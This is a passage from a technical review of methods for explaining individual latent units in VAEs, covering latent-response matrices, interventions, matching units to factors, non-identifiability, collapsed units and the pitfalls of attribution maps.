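A third problem is that the sweep can go outside the range of codes the decoder was trained on. Suppose a unit's value is proportional to horizontal position in dSprites, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its 32 equally spaced values then run from about −1.7 to 1.7, so more than two-fifths of a sweep from −3 to 3 falls outside that range. The images decoded from that part of the sweep don't show how the decoder uses the unit on real images.

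A narrower sweep would fix that, but a code can be unusual even when each of its values is common. Suppose a model encodes rotation in two units, one for the cosine and one for the sine. At 60 degrees, their values are 0.5 and 0.87. If we set the first unit to 0, the code becomes (0, 0.87). Both values occur often in training, but not together, because the training codes lie on a circle of radius 1.

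Changing a unit can move a code away from the training codes, and how much this matters depends on the model. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) examined a β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latent units, trained on the coloured scenes of Shapes3D. Two of its units jointly encoded floor colour, and the training codes formed ten tight clusters, one for each colour. The decoder still produced good images for codes well outside the clusters. For another pair of units, a straight line between two training codes passed through codes that decoded to blurred images with unrealistic shadows. A curved path that stayed close to the training codes avoided these images.

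### Encoding the changed image again

Leeb and colleagues use the model's own encoder, instead of a person, to examine the images. They draw a random code, change one unit, decode the original and changed codes, and encode the two resulting images. They call each new code a latent response. The units whose values differ between the two new codes responded to the change.

Let h(z) be the code that results from decoding z and encoding the image. The response of unit k to a change in unit j, averaged over many random codes, is

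M_jk² = ½ · E[ ( h_k(z with z_j replaced) − h_k(z) )² ]

The old and new values of z_j both come from a standard normal distribution. The squared difference between two such values averages 2, so the factor of ½ makes M_jj equal to 1 when the encoder recovers the unit's value perfectly. For a collapsed unit, M_jj is 0.

In a linear VAE with one unit and an optimal encoder, M_jj equals 1 − σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise that the encoder adds to the unit. A unit with σ = 0.1 scores 0.99, and a collapsed unit with σ = 1 scores 0. In the 24-unit model, M_jj rounded to zero for 13 units.

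The entries for two different units show whether changing one also changes the other after decoding and re-encoding, which a traversal of either unit could easily miss. In the rotation example, we changed (0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87). If the decoder outputs the nearest training image, the shape at 90 degrees, the encoder returns (0, 1). The second unit has risen from 0.87 to 1, although we changed only the first. Changing the second unit affects the first in the same way. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating two units as a single variable when M_jk and M_kj are both positive and about equal.

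This method requires no labels, and it measures every effect on the same scale. A traversal that moves a large object changes more pixels than one that moves a small object, but both can change the position unit by the same amount.

The weakness of this method is that it relies on the encoder for measurement. If the decoder's images contain flaws that real images lack, the encoder may react to those flaws, just as the position unit in the first section reacted to a stray white pixel.

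Leeb and colleagues also interpret the matrix as a causal graph, in which one unit can be the parent of another. This causal language is loose, because the decoder of an ordinary VAE takes all the units as input together, so changing unit 20 cannot alter the value of unit 4 in the same code. The change alters the image, and the encoder then assigns unit 4 a different value when it encodes that image. The matrix cannot show whether the decoder changed two properties of the image or changed one that the encoder registered as two.

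GANs have no encoder, so we would have to train one before computing latent responses. Traversals and decoder maps still work because they use only the generator. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study that found individual neurons in GANs controlling particular visual features.

### Conditioning on a known factor

The response matrix shows which units affect the image but not which factors they stand for. To investigate this when the factors are known, Leeb and colleagues encode a set of images that differ only in one factor, such as scale. They then change each unit only to values it takes in this set and measure whether the unit responds.

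A clean position unit has nearly the same value for every image in the set, because only scale varies. Replacing one of these values with another changes almost nothing, so the unit's entry for scale is close to 0. In a set where only position varies, its entry is close to 1. Repeating this for every factor and unit gives the conditioned response matrix, with one row per factor and one column per unit. (The printed formula draws the starting code from the whole prior instead of from the selected images. Taken literally, this would give a unit roughly the same entry for every factor, so it is probably a slip.)

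To summarise the matrix in one number, Leeb and colleagues add up each unit's largest entry and divide by the sum of all the entries. They rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and call it the causal disentanglement score (CDS). Suppose there are two factors, position and scale, and two units. The first unit has entries of 1.0 for position and 0 for scale, and the second has 0.3 and 0.9. The ratio is 1.9/2.2, or 0.86. With two factors the ratio cannot fall below 0.5, so rescaling maps 0.5 to 0 and gives a score of 0.73.

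The matrix that underlies DCI looks similar, but DCI predicts the factors from the code alone, without using the decoder. A unit can therefore be rated as important for a factor because its value correlates with that factor, even if changing the unit has no effect on the factor in generated images.

In their 24-unit model, Leeb and colleagues found that the DCI matrix linked both unit 4 and unit 20 to scale, while the conditioned response matrix linked only unit 20. Changing unit 20 also produced a response in unit 4, but not the other way round, which they take as the reason for the correlation. The response was modest, at about 0.2 where 1 is full recovery, and the DCI matrix also attributed scale mostly to unit 20. Elsewhere the two matrices largely agreed.

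They also compared the scores on β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D. These are the results for models with 12 units:

| β | CDS | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.21 |

All three scores rise with β. MIG stays low partly because it penalises a model for splitting one factor between two units, as the 24-unit model did with floor colour. CDS measures only whether each unit affects a single factor, so it does not penalise such splits.

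However, a high entry in the conditioned response matrix does not show that the decoded image changed in the chosen factor. Suppose the encoder gives a unit different values for small and large objects, but the decoder uses that unit to change the object's shape. If the encoder can recover the unit's value from the new image, the unit still gets a high entry for scale. Ruling this out requires measuring the decoded images separately.

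### Interventions at four levels

Roy and colleagues intervene on more than the code. Their framework has four levels:

- **Input.** They change one factor in the image and record which units respond. Higgins and colleagues did much the same with their plots of unit means. This is easy on dSprites, but no two CelebA photographs differ only in whether the person is smiling.
- **Code.** They change one unit and measure the difference between the decoded images, as in a traversal.
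- **Activations.** They replace one neuron's activation with the activation it has for another image, then decode the result. This is known as activation patching.
- **Mediation.** They change a factor in the input but let only one component of the network take its new activations. The share of the total effect that remains is the share this component carries.

They define three measures. Causal effect strength (CES) is the squared difference between the images before and after changing one unit, averaged over the data. Specificity is one divided by the entropy of where the changes fall, so it is high when a unit changes only a few pixels. Modularity, which they compute for each layer, is high when changes to different factors affect different neurons.

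None of these measures shows which factor a unit controls. Specificity on dSprites was about 0.19, which, with natural logarithms, is the value a unit would have if it changed 190 pixels equally. A unit could affect an area of that size by moving, enlarging or rotating a shape. A unit for wall colour has a clear meaning even though it changes a large part of the picture, which counts against Roy and colleagues' suggestion that higher specificity means a more meaningful unit. They acknowledge a similar limit of CES, which may be the same for a large object that moves and a faint colour shift across the whole image.

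They trained six models on five data sets with three random seeds each, 90 runs in total. The models were a plain VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4, FactorVAE, a TC-VAE, DIP-VAE-II (which penalises correlations between units) and VQ-VAE (which replaces the continuous code with entries from a learned list). The continuous models had ten latent units. The TC-VAE gave all three parts of the KL term a weight of 1, so its objective was the same as the plain VAE's, and the two models' results were almost identical.

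Their main finding is a trade-off between CES and disentanglement, as measured by DCI. The last column gives the correlation between the two across the continuous models:

| Data set | CES, VAE | CES, β-VAE | DCI, VAE | DCI, β-VAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 | 5.02 | 0.100 | 0.305 | −0.95 |
| Shapes3D | 22.85 | 18.84 | 0.669 | 0.805 | −0.98 |
| CelebA | 15.86 | 14.85 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.18 |
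| SmallNORB | 3.40 | 2.37 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 0.49 |

On MPI3D, the fifth data set, collapsed units made DCI impossible to compute for several models.

Roy and colleagues conclude that the trade-off holds on all five data sets, but only the first two correlations are statistically significant, and even these are based on very few points. The Shapes3D correlation matches the value calculated from just four of the models in their table, two of which have the same objective. Adding DIP-VAE-II changes the correlation to −0.92.

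A simpler description is that β affects both CES and DCI. Raising β from 1 to 16 on dSprites cut CES from 8.1 to 3.1 and raised DCI from 0.09 to 0.57. In FactorVAE, increasing the total correlation penalty eightfold left both unchanged. A higher β weakens some units and blurs the images, so changing a unit alters fewer pixels. These results do not show that disentanglement itself makes units weaker.

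In their 2022 experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar assumed that disentanglement rises with β. This assumption is more plausible given that DCI was considerably higher at β = 8 than at β = 1, both in this sweep and in the models of Leeb and colleagues. However, the sweep used one seed per setting, and DCI fell from 0.47 at β = 4 to 0.38 at β = 8 before rising again. Across three seeds at β = 4, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.47.

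Modularity does not seem to measure separation between factors here. If each factor had its own unit, changing different factors would change different units, and the modularity of the latent layer should be close to 1. But on dSprites, the β-VAE had the highest DCI of the six models and a modularity of only 0.001, compared with 0.132 for the plain VAE. On Shapes3D, the β-VAE also had the higher DCI and the lower modularity.

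The mediation results are also hard to accept as they stand. For shape on dSprites, the β-VAE's first two convolutional layers had mediation strengths of 0.14 and 0.12, and the third had 0.001. Roy and colleagues infer that the third layer merely refines information from the first two. But their encoder is a simple chain, so everything that reaches the code passes through the third layer, and replacing all of that layer's activations would have to reproduce the whole effect. The third layer's value may be so low because they replaced one small part of the layer at a time.

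This kind of intervention works poorly on VQ-VAE, which had a CES of 0.17 on dSprites although it reconstructed images better than any other model. A small change to the code has no effect if the model rounds the code back to the same entry in its list. Since almost no pixels changed, specificity rose to more than 200,000. For such models, Roy and colleagues propose swapping one list entry for another instead.

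### Matching units to factors automatically

Traversals become impractical when a model has hundreds of units. In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024) note that the right coordinate is hard to find in a long code. They propose scores that apply a classifier to the decoded image to check whether changing one part of the code changes only one property, which the conditioned response matrix does not check.

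Barami and colleagues needed an automatic way to match units to factors for a benchmark of models that encode sequences, such as videos and audio recordings. Several of these models have between 64 and 512 latent units, and a factor may be spread over many of them. The benchmark includes two matching methods.

The predictor-based method trains one classifier per factor to predict the factor's value from the code. It then matches the factor to the units with the highest feature importance in that classifier. This is fast, but like DCI, it never runs the decoder. It can also miss units. If two units both encode scale, the classifier may need only one of them and assign no importance to the other, even though changing either would change the object's size.

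The swap-based method takes two samples, exchanges a group of units between them and decodes the results. A judge model then identifies which factor changed. Repeating this many times shows which groups reliably change a factor. Barami and colleagues say this takes more computation but can detect combined effects that the predictor misses.

Swapping groups of units between images takes many trials because some swaps have no effect even when the group is the right one. Two random dSprites images have the same shape a third of the time, and swapping their shape units then changes nothing. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the size of the code: 64 units form 2,016 pairs, and far more groups of three or four. The swapped values come from real samples, unlike the values at the ends of a long traversal, but their combination may never have occurred in the decoder's training.

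The method's results also depend on how accurately a model labels the outputs. Besides ordinary classifiers, Barami and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images without special training. They compared its labels for 100 samples from a set of talking-face videos with human labels. The two agreed on sex every time and on background in 92 per cent of cases, but on lighting in only 72 per cent and on shirt colour in 63 per cent. They suspect that lighting and shirt colour are ambiguous for people as well. If so, a person naming a traversal would also have trouble with them.

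For one of the benchmark's models, automatic matching did slightly better than matching by hand. The test keeps the units matched to one factor fixed, replaces all the others, and checks whether only the chosen factor stays the same. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.70 when the replacements came from other samples and from 0.67 to 0.71 when they were newly generated. These gains are small, but automatic matching would be useful even if it only equalled matching by hand, because it takes no human effort. The gains do not show which of the two automatic methods is better.

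Swapping a unit's value is the more direct test of what the unit changes, because it shows how the decoder's output changes. The predictor is enough if the aim is only to predict a factor from the code.

### When maps and interventions should agree

A unit's decoder map and its traversal should agree for small changes to the unit but can differ widely for larger ones, as with the heart that moved by 20 columns.

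The encoder map has no reason to resemble a traversal. But together, the encoder and decoder maps predict the latent response. By the chain rule, if we change unit j by a small δ, then decode and encode again, unit k changes by about

δ · Σ_i (∂μ_k/∂x_i) · J_ij

This pixel-by-pixel product of an encoder map and a decoder map came up earlier, in the case of an encoder that recovers codes perfectly. It also appears in Leeb and colleagues' analysis of how noise in the code affects the response.

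The prediction requires the plain gradient, computed at the decoded image. A map with a black baseline can give the wrong answer even for a linear encoder. Suppose the position unit adds up (c − 32)/1500 over all white pixels, and the image shows a white rectangle 15 columns wide and 10 rows high, centred on column 32. Moving the rectangle one column to the right turns the 10 pixels in column 25 black and the 10 pixels in column 40 white. The first change raises the unit by 0.047 and the second by 0.053, for a total of 0.1. A map with a black baseline gives column 40 a score of zero, because those pixels were black in the original image, so it predicts a rise of only 0.047.

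This suggests an easy way to test any attribution method applied to a latent unit, which is to make a small change to the latent code and compare the response the map predicts with the actual response. The test would catch errors in the map, but we might be unable to name the factor even if the map passed.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran such tests on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method to score how much each feature contributed to a sentiment classifier. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 Small and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

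For a nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and none significantly predicted their direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, this fell to 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

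Part of this gap comes from comparing two models, not from the attribution methods. The scores explain the classifier, but the effects come from GPT-2 itself, which may use the same features differently. Even so, the agreement between the methods is a warning that several saliency maps of a latent unit can look alike and still be wrong. For the rectangle above, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP with the same black baseline would agree, and both would predict less than half of the response.

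## When is the explanation of a single unit unreliable?

A correct map of a latent unit can still mislead. The unit may appear in only one training run, the decoder may not use it, or it may encode half of a factor while another unit encodes the rest. The attribution method can also add errors. Users can check for most of these problems without labels, and the simplest check is the unit's KL term.

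### Equally good models with different units

Suppose a model has two perfect units, p for horizontal position and s for scale. Their values are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define two new units:

u = (p + s)/√2

v = (s − p)/√2

Suppose two independent standard normal units, p and s, control an object's horizontal position and size. Rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, one of which is u = (p + s)/√2. The new units are also independent and standard normal, because rotation doesn't change a two-dimensional standard normal distribution. If the decoder undoes the rotation before drawing, the new model generates the same images with the same probabilities. But raising u both moves the object to the right and enlarges it. The gradient map of u is the sum of the maps of p and s, divided by √2, so it is a correct map of a unit that represents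 neither position nor size alone.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem arises for any prior density that makes the units independent, not just the normal distribution. There are always infinitely many ways to recompute the code so that its distribution stays the same but every new unit depends on every old one. For example, if two units are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair and convert back. The images are equally likely under the old and new codes, so no method that uses only images can determine which code has the true factors.

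The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data and models, but a method can still succeed if its built-in biases happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and the TC-VAE, on seven data sets, with six regularisation strengths (such as values of β) and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

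On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 per cent, and the other 41 per cent came from the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good one.

Someone with unlabelled data has no reliable way to pick out the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term and the total correlation, among others, and none consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing the method and regularisation strength on one labelled data set and using them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3 per cent of trials, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly argues that papers reporting a high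 score from one setting and one seed show that a good model exists but don't help anyone find it.

### Why VAEs still favour certain axes

β-VAEs often find a clean unit for horizontal position, which would hardly ever happen if any rotation of the latent space were equally good. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) still described the cause as unknown. Later that year, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius traced the effect to the noise that the encoder adds, in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

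The encoder adds noise to each unit separately. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in p and 0.5 in s. If we rotate the axes to u and v, the same noise becomes correlated between them. A standard VAE encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so the rotated model no longer does as well in training.

We can also work out which axes do best. Let c_j be the strength of unit j's decoder map, meaning the sum of its squared pixel values. Noise in the units then adds an expected squared error of about

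Σ_j c_j σ_j²

to the reconstruction. The KL term penalises low noise, so suppose it fixes the product of the σ_j² at 1. With two units, the best division of the noise gives an error of 2√(c₁c₂).

If two decoder maps have strengths 9 and 1 and are perpendicular (their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero), the error is 2√9, or 6. After a 45-degree rotation, both strengths are 5 and the error is 10. Training therefore favours the original axes, where one unit has a large effect on the image and the other a small one. Principal component analysis finds its directions in much the same way.

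Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version. If every unit either has low noise or has collapsed, and the mean codes already reconstruct the images well, the noise does least damage when the decoder maps are perpendicular at every image. (Perpendicular maps can still share pixels. Moving the white bar from the earlier examples changes its two ends in opposite directions, and lengthening it changes them in the same direction, so the products cancel.)

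This explanation was tested by letting the encoder produce correlated noise, which makes every rotation of the latent space equally good again. On dSprites, a variant of the disentanglement score MIG fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. This is good evidence that restricting the encoder to uncorrelated noise causes much of the disentanglement.

However, the favoured axes need not match the factors, and if two perpendicular decoder maps are equally strong, the argument favours no axes at all. With strengths of 4 and 4, the error is 8 before and after any rotation. Moving an upright square sideways changes as many pixels as moving it up or down, so this calculation gives no reason to expect horizontal and vertical units rather than diagonal ones. Higgins and colleagues' model still found horizontal and vertical units on dSprites, so something else must have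 helped.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how little it takes to change the favoured axes. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to every image, designed to make an entangled code cheaper than a disentangled one. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites, where a pixel is either 0 or 1, or by more than 0.175 on Shapes3D. The factors stayed exactly the same. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. These are the average MIG scores over ten seeds:

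| Model | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, pattern | Shapes3D, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, pattern | dSprites, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| TC-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On Shapes3D, the pattern lowered the β-VAE's score nearly to that of an ordinary autoencoder (0.06), while random noise did no harm. On dSprites, though, noise alone accounts for more than half of the β-VAE's drop. The pattern also damaged SlowVAE, which uses the order of images in time and has a proof that it can recover the factors under certain assumptions. PCL also uses time but is not a VAE, and its scores hardly changed.

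VAEs do well on these benchmarks largely because the factors happen to line up with the directions in which the images vary most. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data have this structure.

The preference for perpendicular maps can itself make the explanation of a unit unreliable. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which the true components are not perpendicular. Training with β = 5 started from the true model, but it dropped one component and made the other two perpendicular.

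Separate noise can also be wrong for factors that are independent. A grey patch may be a pale surface in dim light or a dark surface in bright light, so within that image a brighter light implies a darker surface, even if surface and light are unrelated across the data set. Sikka and colleagues point out that independent factors are often linked like this once the image is known, but that a higher β pushes the encoder to treat them as unrelated.

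To check whether a unit depends on the seed, a user can train the model with several seeds and correlate the units' means on the same images across runs. A stable unit has a correlation near 1 or −1 with exactly one unit in each of the other runs. The rotated unit u would have a correlation of 0.71 with both p and s. It is best to compare the values before the maps, because two encoders can return the same values and still have different maps.

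Agreement between runs shows that training favours these axes, but the axes may still not match the factors. All the models trained on Zietlow and colleagues' altered images could in principle learn the same mixture of factors. If retraining takes too much compute, the decoder maps of a single model give some indication of which units might change. Two units with perpendicular maps of nearly equal strength are the most likely to be rotated in another run.

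### Correlated means and uncorrelated samples

Encoder maps explain a unit's mean, but the decoder is trained on the sampled value, which is the mean plus noise. The total correlation penalty in FactorVAE and the TC-VAE also applies to the sampled values.

Locatello and colleagues found that as they increased the regularisation, total correlation generally fell for the samples and rose for the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means. This seems to be a problem for encoder maps, since it suggests that stronger disentangling pressure makes the quantities they explain more alike.

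Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, found a less worrying explanation. They took 9,000 of the trained models that Locatello and colleagues released and sorted the units by how much information they carried. Collapsed units, which they call passive, caused most of the extra correlation. For TC-VAEs on a noisy version of dSprites, the total correlation of the means reached roughly 2 nats with all units included. Without the collapsed units, it was a few hundredths of a nat, and the means and samples gave similar results.

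The reason is that correlation ignores scale. Suppose an informative unit's mean has a standard deviation of 1 over the data set, and a collapsed unit's mean is a copy of it at one-hundredth of the size. The two means have a correlation of 1. The encoder then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the collapsed unit, which hides the copy almost completely, and the correlation between the samples is only about 0.01. In general,

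r(samples) = r(means) · √(R_j · R_k)

where R_j is the share of unit j's total variance that comes from its mean rather than from noise. For an informative unit, R_j is close to 1, so its mean and its samples behave almost identically.

A single collapsed unit can account for a large total correlation. If its mean correlates at 0.99 with the mean of an informative unit, the formula for normal variables, −½ ln(1 − r²), gives a total correlation of 1.96 nats.

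If the encoder computes the collapsed unit as a scaled-down copy of another unit, the two units' maps are also copies of each other. This could partly explain why maps on dSprites became more correlated as β rose in the 2022 experiment.

To check a unit, one can compute its correlations with other units from both the means and the samples. If two units are strongly correlated in the means but not in the samples, at least one of them is mostly noise, and its map should not count as evidence about disentanglement. If they are correlated in both, the overlap is real.

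### Vivid maps of collapsed units

Plotting software often divides each map by its own largest score so that the map fills the colour range. The position unit in the earlier examples gives the leftmost pixels of a heart centred on column 20 a score of about −0.013. A collapsed copy of that unit, whose scores are one-hundredth as large, would give the same pixels about −0.00013. After rescaling, the two maps would look identical.

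The KL term distinguishes collapsed units from informative ones. It is 0.00015 nats for a collapsed unit with μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.99, and 2.3 nats for an informative unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. Printing the KL value next to each unit's map would prevent most mistakes. Showing every map on the same colour scale also helps, although it can hide weaker units.

A unit's average KL value can hide that the unit carries information for some images and not for others. Bonheme and Grzes call such units mixed, and found one in a β-VAE with β = 8 on dSprites. If a unit's KL value is 2.3 nats for a quarter of the images and almost zero for the rest, its average is about 0.6. Its map may be worth reading for the first group but not for the second, so it helps to check the KL value for the specific image. Crabbé and van der Schaar observed that a map can be clear for one image and nearly blank for a similar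 one, which a mixed unit could explain.

Bonheme and Grzes classify units by their noise variance, σ². If σ² hardly varies between images, the unit is collapsed when σ² averages within 0.1 of 1 and active when it averages within 0.1 of 0. They count all other units as mixed, including those that are weakly informative for every image.

Another common rule counts a unit as active if its mean varies enough over the data set, but there is no agreed threshold. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) requires a variance above 0.01. Rolínek and colleagues require a standard deviation above 0.5, which is a variance of 0.25. If the mean and the noise together have a variance of 1, matching the prior, these thresholds correspond to only 0.005 and 0.14 nats of information, so a unit that barely passes the first is useless in practice.

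A collapsed unit's mean can still contain information about the image. Bonheme and Grzes trained simple classifiers to predict the dSprites factors from different groups of units in β-VAEs. Classifiers given samples from the collapsed units did no better than chance, but classifiers given the means beat chance by a margin that grew with β. An encoder map of a collapsed unit may therefore show a real dependence on the image even though the unit has no effect on the decoder's output. The decoder map shows this lack of effect because it is blank for a collapsed unit.

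A unit in a sparse autoencoder can also contain information about a feature without controlling it in the model's output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) reports a unit that was active only on adjectives in a small language model trained on simple English sentences. Fixing the unit at ten values hardly changed the share of adjectives in the model's output.

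### Factors that do not fit on one axis

A VAE's prior treats the units as independent, so a single unit can mix several true factors when those factors are correlated. Suppose that large objects in a data set tend to be bright, with a correlation of 0.8 between size and brightness. A model with one clean unit for each has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or 0.51 nats. With β = 4, this adds about 2 nats to the penalty for each image. If the model used one unit for the sum of size and brightness and another for their difference, the total correlation would be zero. All else being equal, training favours the entangled model, and raising β strengthens this effect.

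Menon and colleagues cite a similar result by Träuble and colleagues, that a perfectly disentangled model does not achieve the best likelihood on correlated data. Experiments on dSprites cannot reveal this problem because the dataset's factors are uncorrelated.

To check whether a unit encodes size alone or the sum of size and brightness, the user has to find images that break the usual pairing, such as large dim objects and small bright ones. A unit that encodes only size has about the same value for large dim objects as for large bright ones, whereas a unit that encodes the sum has a lower value for the dim ones. This check requires labels for at least a small sample. For faces, the user could compare people who wear both heavy makeup and lipstick with people who wear only one of them.

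A single unit cannot give every rotation angle its own value, even when rotation is independent of everything else. As a heart shape turns through a full circle, the encoder's output changes smoothly and ends where it began, so a single unit has to pass through the same values on the way up and on the way down. Two units can give each angle a unique pair of values by placing the angles around a circle, as sine and cosine do.

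The map of either unit alone is then a poor guide. When the heart is upright, at 0 degrees, the cosine is at its maximum and a slight turn barely affects it. Someone who tested the cosine unit on this image would conclude that it ignores rotation. At 90 degrees, the sine unit would fail the same test. It makes more sense to explain the angle θ itself. If the pair follows an exact circle of radius 1, the plain gradient map of the angle is

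cos θ · (map of the sine unit) − sin θ · (map of the cosine unit)

and it responds to a turn at every angle.

An explanation of a rotation unit can also fail when shapes differ in symmetry. An oval looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, so the encoder's output must repeat at those intervals, but a heart looks the same only after a full turn. If the encoder used one pair of units for all three shapes, a turn of 60 degrees could give (0.5, 0.87) for a heart, (−0.5, 0.87) for an oval and (−0.5, −0.87) for a square. An explanation of the first unit based on hearts would then be wrong for squares. Symmetry also affects disentanglement scores, because dSprites gives different rotation labels to squares that look identical, and no encoder can recover those labels.

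Shape class has no natural axis, because a single unit would have to put the heart, the oval or the square between the other two, and none of them belongs there. With two units, the model could place the shapes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The map of one of these units might then show what separates hearts from the other two shapes, which is hard to name if we expect a unit for "shape".

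Scatter plots of the means of each pair of informative units over many images can reveal both cases without labels. A ring suggests a cyclic factor such as rotation, and a few separate clumps suggest a category. In either case, the two units need a joint explanation. The plots may be hard to read if the ring or the clumps extend over three or more units.

### Errors from the attribution method

Even for a stable, informative unit that cleanly encodes one factor, the attribution map depends on choices unrelated to the unit, most obviously the baseline. On dSprites, Integrated Gradients gives scores only to the white shape with a black baseline, and only to the black background with a white one. These two maps of the same unit and image share no highlighted pixels, yet both satisfy completeness. A user should therefore compute the map with at least two baselines before drawing conclusions from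 its blank areas.

The sign of a pixel's score does not reliably show whether a small increase in that pixel would raise or lower the unit's value. Completeness makes the scores sum to the change in the unit's value from the baseline to the image, but it does not determine how the unit behaves near the image. Suppose a unit depends on one pixel x, and compare two encoders, f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x². Both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so with a black baseline, a white pixel gets a score of 1 from each. Dimming the pixel to 0.9 lowers the first encoder's value to 0.9 but raises the second's to 1.17. The plain gradient at x = 1 distinguishes them because it is 1 for the first encoder and −2 for the second.

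Attribution maps can also look convincing because of the image rather than the encoder. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Ghorbani, Adebayo and their colleagues, who noticed that pixel-level maps are very sensitive to generic edges and meaningless fine detail. Arrighi and colleagues chose Grad-CAM, which works on a later layer, because it is less sensitive to these features, though they concede that it has no solid theoretical basis.

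They found that the quality of maps depends on how the network was trained. They compared ordinary image classifiers with classifiers trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of images from the same class together and pushes other codes apart. The contrastive models' maps tended to be more faithful to the model and more stable under small changes to the image, but their maps for different classes were more alike. Separation in the code evidently does not guarantee separate maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar argued the same about latent units, although classifiers with class labels are a loose comparison.

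The user can check how much of a map comes from the image by replacing the encoder's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. On dSprites with a black baseline, only white pixels can receive scores, so the new map will still have the outline of the heart, and comparing the maps by eye is nearly worthless. Comparing the sizes of the scores over the whole image is not much better, because even unrelated maps are strongly correlated by that measure, as in the earlier MNIST example.

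The comparison between the trained and random encoders' maps should use signed scores and only the white pixels, because unrelated maps then have a correlation of about zero on average. If the two maps still agree, the map does not depend on what the encoder learned.

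## Can a model be built so that its units have readable maps?

Researchers have also tried to get readable maps by changing the model itself. Some add a penalty on the maps to the training loss. Others tie chosen units to labelled attributes, or use a decoder that produces a map for every unit as it generates the image.

These changes can make maps look tidier or more separate, but it still isn't safe to name a unit's factor from its map, because a penalty can tidy the map without changing what the unit encodes. Where researchers did name the factors, they relied on labels or on changing the units.

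### A penalty on overlapping maps

Liu and colleagues expected that pushing the attention maps of different units apart would also disentangle the units. Their attention disentanglement loss takes the maps of two units, A and B, and measures how much they overlap:

L_AD = 2 · Σ_p min(A_p, B_p) / Σ_p (A_p + B_p)

Both sums run over every position p in the maps. The loss is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no highlighted position. Liu and colleagues add it to FactorVAE's training loss with a weight λ:

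L = L_FactorVAE + λ · L_AD

On dSprites, the best model trained this way had a FactorVAE score of about 0.90, compared with about 0.82 for the best FactorVAE model and 0.73 for the best β-VAE. It had about the same reconstruction error as the best FactorVAE model, so its gain over that model did not come from sacrificing image quality.

This is a sizeable improvement, but the evidence for it is thin. The text gives one best score per method and no spread across random seeds, even though seeds strongly affect disentanglement. Liu and colleagues report in their supplement that they ran no hyperparameter search and gave the model 32 latent units. It is unclear whether the baselines also had 32 units. Liu and colleagues describe the experimental setting as the same for all methods, but both baseline scores match figures that Kim and Mnih had already published.

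The loss can also fall without any change in what the units encode, because attention maps discard negative values. Suppose two units both have the values (3, −2) at two positions. Setting the negative values to zero makes both maps (3, 0), and the loss is 1. If we reverse one unit's sign, its map becomes (0, 2) and the loss drops to 0, although the new model is equivalent to the original.

The loss also depends on the strength of the maps. If two maps have the same pattern but one is a tenth as strong, the loss is 2 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.18. A collapsed unit with a very faint map therefore counts as well separated from every other unit by this measure.

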